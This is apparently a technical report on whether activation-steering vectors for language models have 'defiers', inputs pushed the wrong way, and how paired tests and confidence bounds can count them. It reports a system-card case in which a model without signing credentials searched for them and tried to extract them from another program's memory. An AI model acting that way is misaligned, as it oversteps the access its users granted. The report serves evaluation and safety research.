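# Testing whether steering interventions have defiers, using principal stratification

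## Steering and the four ways an input can respond

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Someone who wants a chatbot to refuse more harmful requests, or to flatter its users less, can add a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state on every run, without retraining it. The method takes little compute, and on average it often works. But a change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests overall may also make it answer a few that it used to refuse. Statisticians who study medical trials and social programmes call a unit that responds backwards in this way a *defier*, and for some three decades they have argued about when it is safe to assume that there are none. Whether their tools can establish that a steered model has no defiers depends on details of both steering and the statistical methods.

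### How steering works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long vector of numbers for every token, and that vector is the activation. Most steering targets the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and writes back to. The model picks its next token from what has built up there, which is why, as *VIAS* (2026) explains in a method for steering several values at once, editing the stream changes what the model does. If h is the activation at some layer, steering replaces it with

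h + αv

where v is the steering vector, the same for every input, and α is a multiplier that sets the strength. The model's weights stay as they were.

The usual way to get v is to subtract one average from another. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, followed a recipe by Rimsky and colleagues, Contrastive Activation Addition. They took questions with two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which showed the trait they wanted and one of which did not. For each question they recorded the activation at the answer token with the trait-showing answer in place, recorded it again with the other answer, and took the difference. The mean of those differences over n questions is the vector:

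v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, answer with the trait) − a(question, answer without it)]

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions share, such as the topic of the question. Tan and colleagues also shuffled which letter stood for the trait, because otherwise the vector might have captured mostly the difference between "A" and "B".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a refusal vector due to Arditi and colleagues, which is the average activation on prompts that the model refuses minus the average on matched prompts that it should help with. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists other methods. One uses a single pair of prompts, another shifts only the attention heads (small components within a layer) that best separate true statements from false ones, and a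 third replaces the mean with the main axis of variation among the differences. The problem of defiers arises for all these methods because each applies the same edit to different inputs.

Tan and colleagues tried multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. A multiplier of zero leaves the model unsteered, and a negative one subtracts the vector, which should push the model away from the trait. A multiplier of 1 is not equally strong in every model, because activations are larger in some layers and architectures than in others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also reports the size of the added vector relative to the typical size of the activations at that layer. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and settled on layer 13 for one model and layer 21 for another. Changing the layer or the multiplier creates a different intervention, which may reverse different inputs. Any claim about defiers is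 therefore specific to one combination of model, vector, layer and multiplier.

### Two outcomes for every input

We hold all of those fixed and assume for now that the model always gives the same output to the same input. We also assume that a grader scores each output without error, giving 1 if it shows the target behaviour and 0 if it does not. Each input i then has two *potential outcomes*: Yᵢ(1), the score with steering, and Yᵢ(0), the score without. The effect of steering on that input is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), which can be 1, 0 or −1. There are four possible pairs of outcomes.

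| | Behaviour present when steered | Behaviour absent when steered |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour present when unsteered** | Always-taker | Defier |
| **Behaviour absent when unsteered** | Complier | Never-taker |

If the target behaviour is refusal of a harmful request, a complier is a request that the model refuses only when steered, and a defier is one that it refuses only when not steered. "Complier" here describes an input on which steering has the intended effect, whereas people in AI safety often say that a model "complies" when it goes along with a harmful request.

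The names fit better in their original setting, medical trials in which some participants do not take the treatment they are assigned. Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young (2025), in *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance*, give the same four-way table for these trials. A complier takes the treatment only if assigned to it, and a defier always does the opposite of the assignment. These types describe which treatment a person takes, not the health outcome that follows. Steering has no such intermediate step when the operator controls the switch, so the types can describe the outcome directly. Christy and Kowalski (2026), in *Counting Defiers*, use them this way for smokers whom a doctor offers money to quit. Their defier would have quit without the money but keeps smoking with it, perhaps because the payment crowds out the smoker's own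 reasons. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* applies blunter labels to patients' survival: always-survivors, protected, harmed (the defiers) and never-survivors.

Each cell of the table is a *principal stratum*, a group of units that share the same pair of potential outcomes. The course slides *Principal Stratification* trace the basic idea to Robins in 1986 and credit Frangakis and Rubin with coining the term in 2002. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin), a 1993 working paper that became a journal article in 1996, developed the idea for trials with non-compliance. For the word "defiers", an earlier paper by Kowalski, also titled *Counting Defiers* (2019), cites Balke and Pearl in 1993 alongside the 1996 article. The strata are useful because treatment does not move units between them. A request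 in the defier stratum belongs there whether or not anyone steers the model on it. This is not true of groups defined by results. For example, "requests that the steered model answered" includes both defiers and never-takers, but the vector caused the answer only for the defiers.

### Monotonicity, and why it might fail

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that the defier cell is empty, so Yᵢ(1) ≥ Yᵢ(0) for every input i. Imbens and Angrist (1994) introduced it in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* to prevent effects from cancelling out. Their version lets the common direction be up or down. If a policy draws some people into a programme and drives others out, the two groups' results can offset each other, and a comparison of averages may show no effect, or a negative one, even when the programme helps everybody who joins it.

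In one of Imbens and Angrist's examples, the Vietnam-era draft lottery, men assigned low numbers were more likely to serve. Monotonicity requires that anyone who would have served with a high number would also have served with a low one, which seems plausible. In another, two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and one admits more people. Monotonicity then requires the lenient official to admit everyone the strict one would have admitted, which Imbens and Angrist thought unlikely if admission depends on several criteria. A steered model and its unsteered original seem much like the two officials. They receive the same requests and one refuses more often, but its refusals may not include all of the other's.

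Monotonicity would hold if the model refused whenever an internal refusal score passed a threshold and the steering vector raised that score equally on every input, because no request could then go from refused to answered. This is roughly what people hope for when they speak of a "refusal direction". Imbens and Angrist note that a standard economic model satisfies monotonicity in the same way: people take part when a hidden score passes a threshold, and the policy shifts every score by the same amount. But Barez and colleagues warn that a steering intervention may affect several features at once and interact nonlinearly with the computation already under way, and either would violate these assumptions. Tan and colleagues did find inputs on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. Monotonicity for steering therefore needs evidence other than the average effect.

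### Two vectors with the same average

Suppose a developer tests two refusal vectors on the same 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 60 of them without steering and 80 with either vector.

| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 60 | 45 |
| Compliers | 20 | 35 |
| Defiers | 0 | 15 |
| Never-takers | 20 | 5 |
| **Refused without steering** | 60 | 60 |
| **Refused with steering** | 80 | 80 |

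The unsteered refusals are the always-takers plus the defiers. The steered refusals are the always-takers plus the compliers. Subtract, and the always-takers vanish:

average effect = share of compliers − share of defiers

Subtracting defiers from compliers gives 20 − 0 for A and 35 − 15 for B, which is 20 points in both cases. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them, because the two refusal rates and the total of 100 give only three equations for four unknowns. If d is the number of defiers, then 20 + d compliers, 60 − d always-takers and 20 − d never-takers fit the observed rates for any whole number d from 0 to 20. Christy and Kowalski make the same point with six smokers. If two of the three who were offered money quit, and one of the three who were not offered money also quit, the estimated rates fit a group with zero, one or two defiers.

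A developer who cares only about how many harmful requests get answered could treat the two vectors as equivalent, since both leave 20. But the model would have answered all 20 of A's requests without steering, whereas B itself caused the model to answer 15 of its 20. If those 15 are the most dangerous requests on the list, B has made the model worse in the way that matters, even though the model answers fewer harmful requests overall. B also has more potential if steering can be applied selectively. It changes the result on 50 requests and A on only 20, so a developer who could recognise B's defiers in advance and leave steering off for them would get 95 refusals, compared with at most 80 under A. Both judging the harm and steering selectively require the developer to know which requests fall in which cell.

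### Running the same input twice

A doctor cannot fill in that table by observing patients. Imbens and Angrist note that a person's responses with and without treatment are "never observed for the same individual", and they call monotonicity "fundamentally untestable". A patient could take the drug one month and a placebo the next, but by then the patient is older, perhaps partly cured, and remembers the first month, so the two results don't show how the same person in the same condition would respond to each.

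A developer can observe a language model's response to the same request both with and without steering, which avoids this problem, at least in this form. The steering vector sits outside the weights, so removing it restores the original model exactly, and a run that starts from a fresh copy of the prompt is unaffected by earlier runs. After running the request both ways, the developer can look up its type in the table. One request that goes from refused to answered when steered disproves monotonicity for that vector. Imbens and Angrist could not test this assumption because each person shows only one of the two responses.

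The two runs must share everything except the vector, including hidden instructions and the earlier conversation. The earlier conversation is easy to get wrong because a steered first reply changes what the user types next. In a long exchange, the "input" therefore has to mean the whole text up to the reply under test. Paired runs are possible in the laboratory, but logs from a live service that steers half of its traffic show each request under only one condition, so the analyst, like the doctor, cannot compare both outcomes for the same input.

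No published work appears to apply principal stratification to steering, so this report has to combine the two literatures. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) comes closest. It combines steering with potential outcomes, but it estimates average effects of texts.

### What "no defiers" can mean

Suppose the developer runs all 100 requests with and without vector A and finds no reversals. The developer might then say "this vector has no defiers", but the strength of that claim depends heavily on what it means.

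The claim that there are no defiers may be only about the test set, meaning that none of these 100 requests reverses. Two runs per request are enough to check this if the outputs do not vary and the grader makes no mistakes. They do not show whether a request outside the test set would reverse.

The claim may instead be about a population, for example that fewer than one in a hundred of the harmful requests that users will send next month would reverse. How well the 100 requests support such a claim depends on where they came from. If they are a random sample of that traffic, we can put a statistical upper bound on the share of defiers, though it will be above zero. If the developer wrote them, applying the results to next month's traffic is a matter of judgement. Christy and Kowalski make this distinction in medicine. A doctor responsible for the patients in one clinic and an official planning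 a policy for everyone are asking about different groups, so the same experiment can be much more informative for one than for the other.

The strongest reading, which is monotonicity taken literally, covers every input the model could receive. This is close to the standard Tan and colleagues set when they write that useful steering vectors must shift behaviour in the desired direction for all inputs. A single defier would refute the claim, but testing cannot confirm it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just twenty tokens. Support would have to come from an argument about the mechanism, such as a proof that the vector can only raise the refusal score. This reading still matters because attackers search for inputs that fail, which need not resemble a random sample.

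## How often steering moves inputs the wrong way

Most early evaluations of steering vectors reported only the average effect over a dataset, which cannot distinguish a vector with no defiers from one with many. Tan and colleagues were the first to publish how the effect varies across inputs. They found that it often has the wrong sign, and a later team found the same. Both teams measured a score rather than the model's final answer, so their figures do not directly show which inputs are defiers or how many there are.

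### Scores for single inputs

Most of the 40 datasets came from questions about behaviour and opinions that Perez and colleagues had a language model write, 1,000 per trait. A typical question gives a statement, such as that working in secret would serve the speaker's goals, and asks the model whether it would say it. The answer options "Yes" and "No" appear under the letters (A) and (B). Tan and colleagues built each vector from 40% of the questions, chose the layer using another 10%, and tested on the remaining half. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

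Their score captures how strongly the model leans towards an answer. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The score is

m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(other answer)

The two answers are equally likely at m = 0, and the answer with the trait is about seven times as likely as the other at m = 2. For each question, the team computed m at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call its slope *steerability*. An input is *anti-steerable* if the slope is negative, which means that adding more of the vector tends to make the trait less likely.

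In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. On questions about accepting a new goal no more dangerous than the old one, most slopes lay around a high median, though with a wide spread. On questions about taking a small reward now over a larger one later, the slopes formed two clusters, and in some datasets with two clusters, one lay below zero. Steerability depended more on the trait than on the model. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too (a rank correlation of 0.77), and the agreement extended to Llama-3.1-70b and Gemma-2-2b.

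Tan and colleagues also tested vectors built from ordinary prompts after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as telling the model that nobody was watching it. The instruction went into either the user's message or the system message, the hidden text that sets up a chatbot. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets with and without the instruction, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was smaller with it. Vectors also carried over somewhat less well when the instruction alone changed the model's behaviour a lot, which is a problem for a method meant to produce behaviour the model does not normally show. The rank correlations compare whole datasets, so they do not show whether the same inputs reverse under both prompts. A developer who finds no defiers under one system message would have to test again under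 another.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured something closer to what a developer needs. They took 36 datasets from the same collection and the same Llama model, built each vector from 250 questions, and tested it on 500 others. In place of a slope they used the change in score at a single strength, a multiplier of 1:

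Δm = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

An input counts as anti-steerable here if Δm is below zero. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The team also tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vectors, adding instructions or worked examples. None was clearly best. All seven raised the score on average, but each moved 29% to 43% of inputs the wrong way.

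*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports that between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs were anti-steerable in the six datasets that steered best, depending on the prompt version. In the six that steered worst, around half were anti-steerable, and for some prompt versions even the average effect was negative. Braun also found that two vectors for the same trait that did equally well on average often helped different inputs. For some pairs, the effects on individual inputs were negatively correlated. Whether an input moves the wrong way therefore depends on the vector as well as the input. A developer who rebuilds a vector from differently worded prompts may get the same average effect but move different inputs the wrong way.

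### From a falling score to a changed answer

Suppose that the model always gives the answer with the higher logit. The outcome Y is then 1 when m is above zero, and 0 otherwise. A defier has to start with m above zero and end with m at zero or below, which is possible only if steering lowers the score by at least as much as the input's head start:

0 < m(unsteered) ≤ −Δm

Δm is therefore negative for every defier. At any given strength, the defiers are a subset of the anti-steerable inputs, so the share of anti-steerable inputs is an upper bound on the share of defiers. The share of defiers may be much smaller, as an example with four invented inputs shows.

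| m unsteered | m steered | Did the score fall? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Always-taker |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | Defier |
| −1 | −3 | Yes | Never-taker |
| −1 | 1 | No | Complier |

Three of the four are anti-steerable and one is a defier. By the same argument, at most about a third of the test inputs in Braun and colleagues' study were defiers at a multiplier of 1, and at most 3% in the best dataset. The figures set no lower limit, because a dataset in which half the inputs are anti-steerable could contain no defiers if every score that fell was already negative or stayed above zero. The inputs at risk are those with a small positive score before steering, where the model only just favours the target behaviour. Counting the defiers would not require a new experiment, since the runs already produced both scores for every input.

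The ceiling does not apply to the slopes that Tan and colleagues reported. Their seven multipliers are evenly spaced around zero, so the formula for a least-squares line reduces to

slope = [0.5 × (m(0.5) − m(−0.5)) + (m(1) − m(−1)) + 1.5 × (m(1.5) − m(−1.5))] / 7

where m(0.5) is the score at a multiplier of 0.5, and so on. The unsteered score m(0) has dropped out. The slope compares adding the vector with subtracting it, whereas a defier is defined by comparing the vector with nothing. Take an input whose scores, from the lowest multiplier to the highest, are −4, −3, −1, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Its slope is about 1.1, so it counts as steerable. But the model shows the trait unsteered (m = 1) and loses it at a multiplier of 1 (m = −0.5), which makes the input a defier. If every score rose or fell in a straight line, the two measures would agree about the sign. The more a curve bends, the less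 its slope reveals about any single strength.

Both teams used multiple-choice questions, and neither counted reversals in free text. Tan and colleagues defend the format by arguing that once a model has written (A) or (B), the rest of its answer usually fits the letter. That is reasonable for this kind of question. But whether a chatbot refuses a request a few sentences into its reply is a different outcome, and one third is not a good guess for the share of inputs that would reverse there.

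### Answer letters and scattered directions

Tan and colleagues suspected that vectors built to promote a trait suppressed it on the worst datasets because they had captured something besides the trait, even though the answers had been shuffled to prevent this. When they split the test questions by which letter and which word ("Yes" or "No") stood for the trait, the average slope differed greatly between the groups. The vector for accepting a harmless new goal worked better when (B) was the trait answer, and one for self-awareness worked better when (A) was. Across datasets, steering also tended to work better when the trait answer was "Yes".

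A vector that partly encodes "choose (B)" would help on questions where (B) shows the trait and hurt on the rest, which could explain the two clusters. This is different from a language model's constant preference for one letter, which shifts the score by the same amount with and without steering. That preference cancels out of the difference, so correcting for it doesn't remove the reversals. In some datasets the letter and the word together accounted for much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Reversals caused by answer letters would presumably disappear in ordinary conversation, which has no answer letters, though other accidental features of the prompt could cause reversals there.

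Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations. The average of the differences that make up a steering vector represents each of them well if they all point roughly the same way, but may suit few of the inputs if they scatter. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Datasets with higher similarity between the individual differences and the final vector had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

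A related measure did about as well. The team projected every activation onto the line along which the vector points, and asked how well the examples with the trait separated from those without it:

d′ = |mean with trait − mean without| / √(average of the two variances)

The two groups were far apart on this line in the datasets where steering worked well, but overlapped in the others. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

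The correlation across 36 datasets is statistically significant, but the causal reading is less certain, and one of the thesis's own results counts against it. When prompts included instructions or worked examples, the differences agreed much more closely with each other, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Part of the agreement probably came from the added text, which was the same for every question. So a developer can raise the similarity without making steering more reliable.

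Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship in a broader test. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to deception, and had GPT-4.1 grade free-text answers. The distance between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with how strongly the answers showed the trait. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Bas and Novak did not divide the distance by the spread, as d′ does, and they measured the average trait score rather than the share of inputs that moved the wrong way. But together they make it hard to treat the geometry as a general predictor. At best, it can indicate that a dataset is likely to contain many anti-steerable inputs, but not which inputs those are, and a high d′ is no evidence that there are no defiers.

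### When the vector favours the likelier answer

A more recent paper, *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), predicts which inputs will move the wrong way. It calls the set of all texts that express the same answer an answer basin, and the total probability that the model gives to that set the answer's mass. It proposes that directions built from labels such as "correct" and "wrong" largely follow mass. When a model usually gives the correct answer more mass, the average difference between correct and wrong answers is also the average difference between likelier and less likely ones. Adding the direction would then favour whichever answer the model already preferred, so inputs where it preferred a wrong answer would move the wrong way.

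They tested this on Gemma-3-4B-PT, a small model without chat training, using questions from BBQ (a test of social bias) and SafetyBench (a test of knowledge about safety). For each dataset, they built one vector from correct-minus-wrong differences, using only questions where the correct answer had more probability mass than the wrong one, and then held the vector fixed. On new questions of the same kind, steering raised the log-probability of the correct answer more than that of the wrong one, but on questions where the wrong answer had more mass, it raised the wrong answer's more. This happened on both datasets, with 100 questions of each kind from BBQ and 300 of each kind from SafetyBench.

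Let the target behaviour be the correct answer, and let m be the logarithm of the correct answer's probability mass divided by the wrong answer's. Under the hypothesis, steering raises m when m is positive and lowers it when m is negative. A score of 2 might go to 3, and a score of −2 to −3, but no score crosses zero. Every anti-steerable input is then a never-taker for which steering makes the wrong answer even more likely relative to the correct one. If the hypothesis held exactly, half the inputs in a two-answer dataset could be anti-steerable without any being defiers. There would be no compliers either, because the vector would never change which answer is more likely. Steering does change behaviour in other experiments, so the hypothesis cannot be a complete explanation, but it may account for much of the anti-steerable share that Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues measured.

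The choice of training questions matters under this account. Yu and colleagues built one vector from 80 questions where the correct answer had more mass than the wrong one, and another from 80 where it had less. They subtracted wrong from correct both times, but the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection. They also found that in Qwen2.5-7B, questions with a larger gap in mass gave difference vectors that were longer and more similar in direction. So the similarity Braun and colleagues found in easily steered datasets may partly reflect how strongly the model already favored one answer.

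But the steering evidence is limited. It comes from one model with four billion parameters, steered weakly, at no more than a tenth of the vector's full length. It also concerns which answer gained more, not whether the model's choice changed. Nobody has yet checked whether mass explains the reversals in the 40 datasets where Tan and colleagues first saw them.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

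A score taken at the answer letter misses anything that happens later in a long reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied replies in which a steered model drifts off topic and then returns to it. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered each reply towards an unrelated topic. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many components, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability, although the vector was still active.

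The team set the strength of each direction so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance, and had another language model find the restarts and grade each attempt. Of 4,877 steered replies from Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% contained a restart, and 3.8% contained one that improved the answer. The rate of successful restarts was below 1% in the four smaller models. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. The effect does not depend on the sparse autoencoder, since vectors built by contrasting Wikipedia text gave a rate of 3.6%.

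Much of this seems to be a reaction to the text already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. But the text does not explain everything that follows. In their comparison of steered continuations, the continuation scored 8.7 on a relevance scale with no text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The experiment does not show whether the correction is simply a stronger cue than the matched passage or some process inside the model is offsetting the vector.

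When a steered model recovers, it has mostly failed to respond to the steering. The target behaviour is talk about body positions. The unsteered model does not produce it and the steered model's reply ends without it, so a grader who scores the end of the reply would record the input as a never-taker. A grader who scores the whole reply would find the topic present and record a complier. Neither scoring rule makes the input a defier, but the choice changes its type, so a developer who tests free text has to fix the rule before counting anything. When McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic, successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

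These percentages count only restarts that are explicit in the reply's wording. They exclude replies that drift back without one, so 3.8% is not an estimate of how often steering wears off. The team also did not test steering towards or away from harmful content, where recovery could undo a safety measure.

### When more steering does less

For most of the 50 behaviours Bas and Novak tested, the trait peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded as they raised the multiplier from 1 to 20. The coherence and relevance of the answers fell throughout, so at the top of the range the trait was probably disappearing along with readable text. McKenzie and colleagues saw most restarts slightly below the calibrated level, because weaker steering left little to correct and stronger steering produced repetitive text.

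A decline can also begin while the text is still coherent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a limited group of partners in April 2026, describes such a case. A user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. Anthropic labels one of the components active at the time "unsafe and risky code".

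Researchers at the company then steered the model on this transcript with that component and sampled new continuations. Amplifying the component at moderate strength made the search for credentials rarer, although it might be expected to encourage it, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Subtracting the component also made the search rarer, but because the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. A straight line fitted to the search rate against steering strength could therefore have a slope near zero even though steering in either direction had a large effect.

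Anthropic suggests that the component represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so amplifying it a little makes the action more prominent, while amplifying it a lot triggers a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the component support this explanation. They were all negative and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top, though the similarity was only 0.13. In some other settings, moderate amplification did make the misaligned action more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths.

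If the target behaviour is the risky action, an input on which the unsteered model takes the action could be an always-taker at moderate strength and a defier at high strength. An input on which the unsteered model does not take the action could be a complier at moderate strength and a never-taker at high strength. The reversal is welcome here because the model refuses to do something dangerous. But a developer who amplified the component to provoke refusals could get more of the dangerous action if the steering strength was too low.

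This evidence is narrow. The published curve covers one component and one transcript in an early version of the model, and a language model judged whether the search went on. Anthropic does not give curves or the number of cases for the settings in which the effect rose and then reversed. The published curve also plots rates over repeated samples, because the same transcript sometimes led to a search and sometimes did not, even at a fixed strength. A drop in such a rate does not fit the definition of a defier used so far, which assumes that each input has one fixed outcome with steering and one without.

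## Running every input with and without steering

The definition of a defier is easiest to apply when the same input always produces the same output. A developer can come close to this with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling one. The developer can then find and count the defiers in a test set by running every input with and without the steering vector and comparing the outputs.

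Greedy decoding does not guarantee repeatable outputs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on shrinking small decision models, cites measurements by Blagojevich and Sunderland in which a different software engine, a restart or a different batch of inputs was enough to change some decisions. A developer can check for this by running the unsteered model twice on the whole test set. If any answers differ, a difference between the steered and unsteered runs may not be caused by the steering vector.

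### The paired table

Suppose a developer tests a refusal vector on 1,000 harmful requests and gets these counts.

| | Refused when steered | Answered when steered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused when unsteered** | 585 | 15 | 600 |
| **Answered when unsteered** | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| **Total** | 705 | 295 | 1,000 |

The developer has seen both outcomes for every request, so the four inner cells give the sizes of the four principal strata: 585 always-takers, 120 compliers, 15 defiers and 280 never-takers. The totals alone are consistent with any number of defiers from 0 to 295.

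Any one of the 15 defiers refutes monotonicity for this vector, provided that the two runs differed only in the vector and the grader was right about both outputs. For the tested requests, 15 is an exact count, with no margin of error. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) makes the same point about comparing two models. Unless the prompts are a sample from a larger population, the gap between the models on those prompts is a fixed quantity, and there is no hypothesis to test.

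The defiers are 1.5% of all the requests but 2.5% of the 600 that the unsteered model refused. The second figure matters because steering can remove the target behaviour only where the unsteered model shows it. If the unsteered model had refused 10 of the 1,000 requests, the test could have found at most 10 defiers, and finding none would be weak evidence about what steering does to requests the model normally refuses.

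### What McNemar's test asks

The standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's, from 1947. It uses only the inputs whose outcome changed:

statistic = (compliers − defiers)² / (compliers + defiers)

The McNemar test's null hypothesis is that the success rate is the same with and without steering (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*). If so, each changed input is equally likely to have changed in either direction. For the refusal vector, the McNemar statistic is (120 − 15)² / 135, or about 82. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the average benefit of 10.5 points is far larger than chance would explain.

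McNemar's test is a test of the average effect, which is the share of compliers minus the share of defiers, so a significant result does not rule out defiers. Here, 120 compliers and 15 defiers give a statistic of 82. With 15 of each, the statistic would be zero. With 5 compliers and no defiers, an exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant even though no input reversed. The formula leaves out unchanged inputs, so the statistic would be 82 whether the developer tested 150 inputs, a tenth of them defiers, or 100,000.

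Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran a paired test of this kind on a real model. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes meets a mildly awkward request, such as one to draft a message with an unkind premise, by asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The study took 100 such requests and used half of them to build a vector, subtracting the average activation on requests that the model answered from the average on those where it asked a question. On the other half, it removed that direction from the residual stream at every layer:

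h → h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. The amount removed depends on the input, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, but the paired table works in the same way. Decoding was greedy, and a panel of language models labelled the replies.

The target behaviour is a reply without a clarifying question. Of the 50 test requests, 14 were compliers and 2 were defiers (p = 0.004). A new vector, built from the second half of the requests and tested on the first, produced 18 compliers and no defiers (p = 0.0000076). Unless the panel mislabelled them, the two defiers refute monotonicity for the first vector, despite its clear average effect.

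Removing a random direction from the same 50 requests changed four labels. The published totals fell from 21 clarifying questions to 19, which implies that three requests stopped getting a clarifying question and one started getting one. An occasional reversal may therefore result from any disturbance to the model and have little to do with the vector's direction. The two requests would still be defiers, because the definition depends on what the intervention did to them, not why.

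### How many defiers a clean test can miss

The second vector had no defiers among 50 requests. To see how much that shows about other requests of the same kind, let q be the share of defiers in the population from which the test inputs came. If the inputs are independent, the chance that a sample of n contains no defier is

(1 − q)ⁿ

This chance falls as q rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which it reaches 5%, since with any larger share a clean test would be even less likely. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

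upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Inputs tested, none a defier | 95% upper limit on the share of defiers |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Unless the sample is small, 3/n is a good approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for a different problem, certifying that a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags fewer than one human author in a thousand. The paper also warns against reading the limit as a probability about q. The 95% means that if many developers each ran an independent test of a fixed size, the limit would be at or above the true share at least 95% of the time.

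Despite its tiny p-value, Jalal-Kamali's second vector could therefore reverse up to 5.8% of similar requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to harmful outputs. An output with a true rate of one in a thousand would not appear in 59% of tests with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. Even the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, would miss it 12% of the time.

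When the test does find defiers, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact interval for their share in the population. Its lower end is the share at which a sample would contain 15 or more defiers only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the share at which it would contain 15 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. With k defiers among n inputs, the ends are quantiles of the beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions:

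lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

For 15 defiers among 1,000 inputs, the interval runs from 0.84% to 2.46%. This interval is two-sided, whereas the limits in the table put the whole 5% on one side. If a test of 1,000 inputs finds no defiers, the upper end of the two-sided interval is 0.37%.

The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors works badly here. For 15 defiers it gives 0.75% to 2.25%, which is too low at both ends. For zero defiers it gives an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply that a test of any size proves monotonicity if it finds no defiers. The exact interval after such a test always includes zero and extends above it, so no finite sample can distinguish a population without defiers from one with very few.

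### What the limits assume

The formulas treat the test inputs as independent draws from the population the developer cares about. A clean test on requests from a public benchmark gives a limit for requests like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user messages and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other roughly three times as much as they resembled the messages. That comparison covered ordinary use, so it does not show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. But it does show that benchmark prompts can differ a lot from real messages, and a limit for one population cannot be applied to the other without further argument.

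The developer must also not have used the test inputs to choose the vector, layer or strength. Suppose a developer tries 20 vectors on the same 1,000 inputs, and each vector has a true defier share of 0.3%. Each vector has about a 5% chance of showing no defiers. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one vector showed none, and the developer would then report that its share of defiers was very probably below 0.3%. Making every choice on other data avoids this problem. Tan and colleagues did so for the layer, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) chose both layer and strength on a separate development set. Stopping the test early because it is going well, or extending it because it is not, also invalidates the limits, which assume a sample size fixed in advance.

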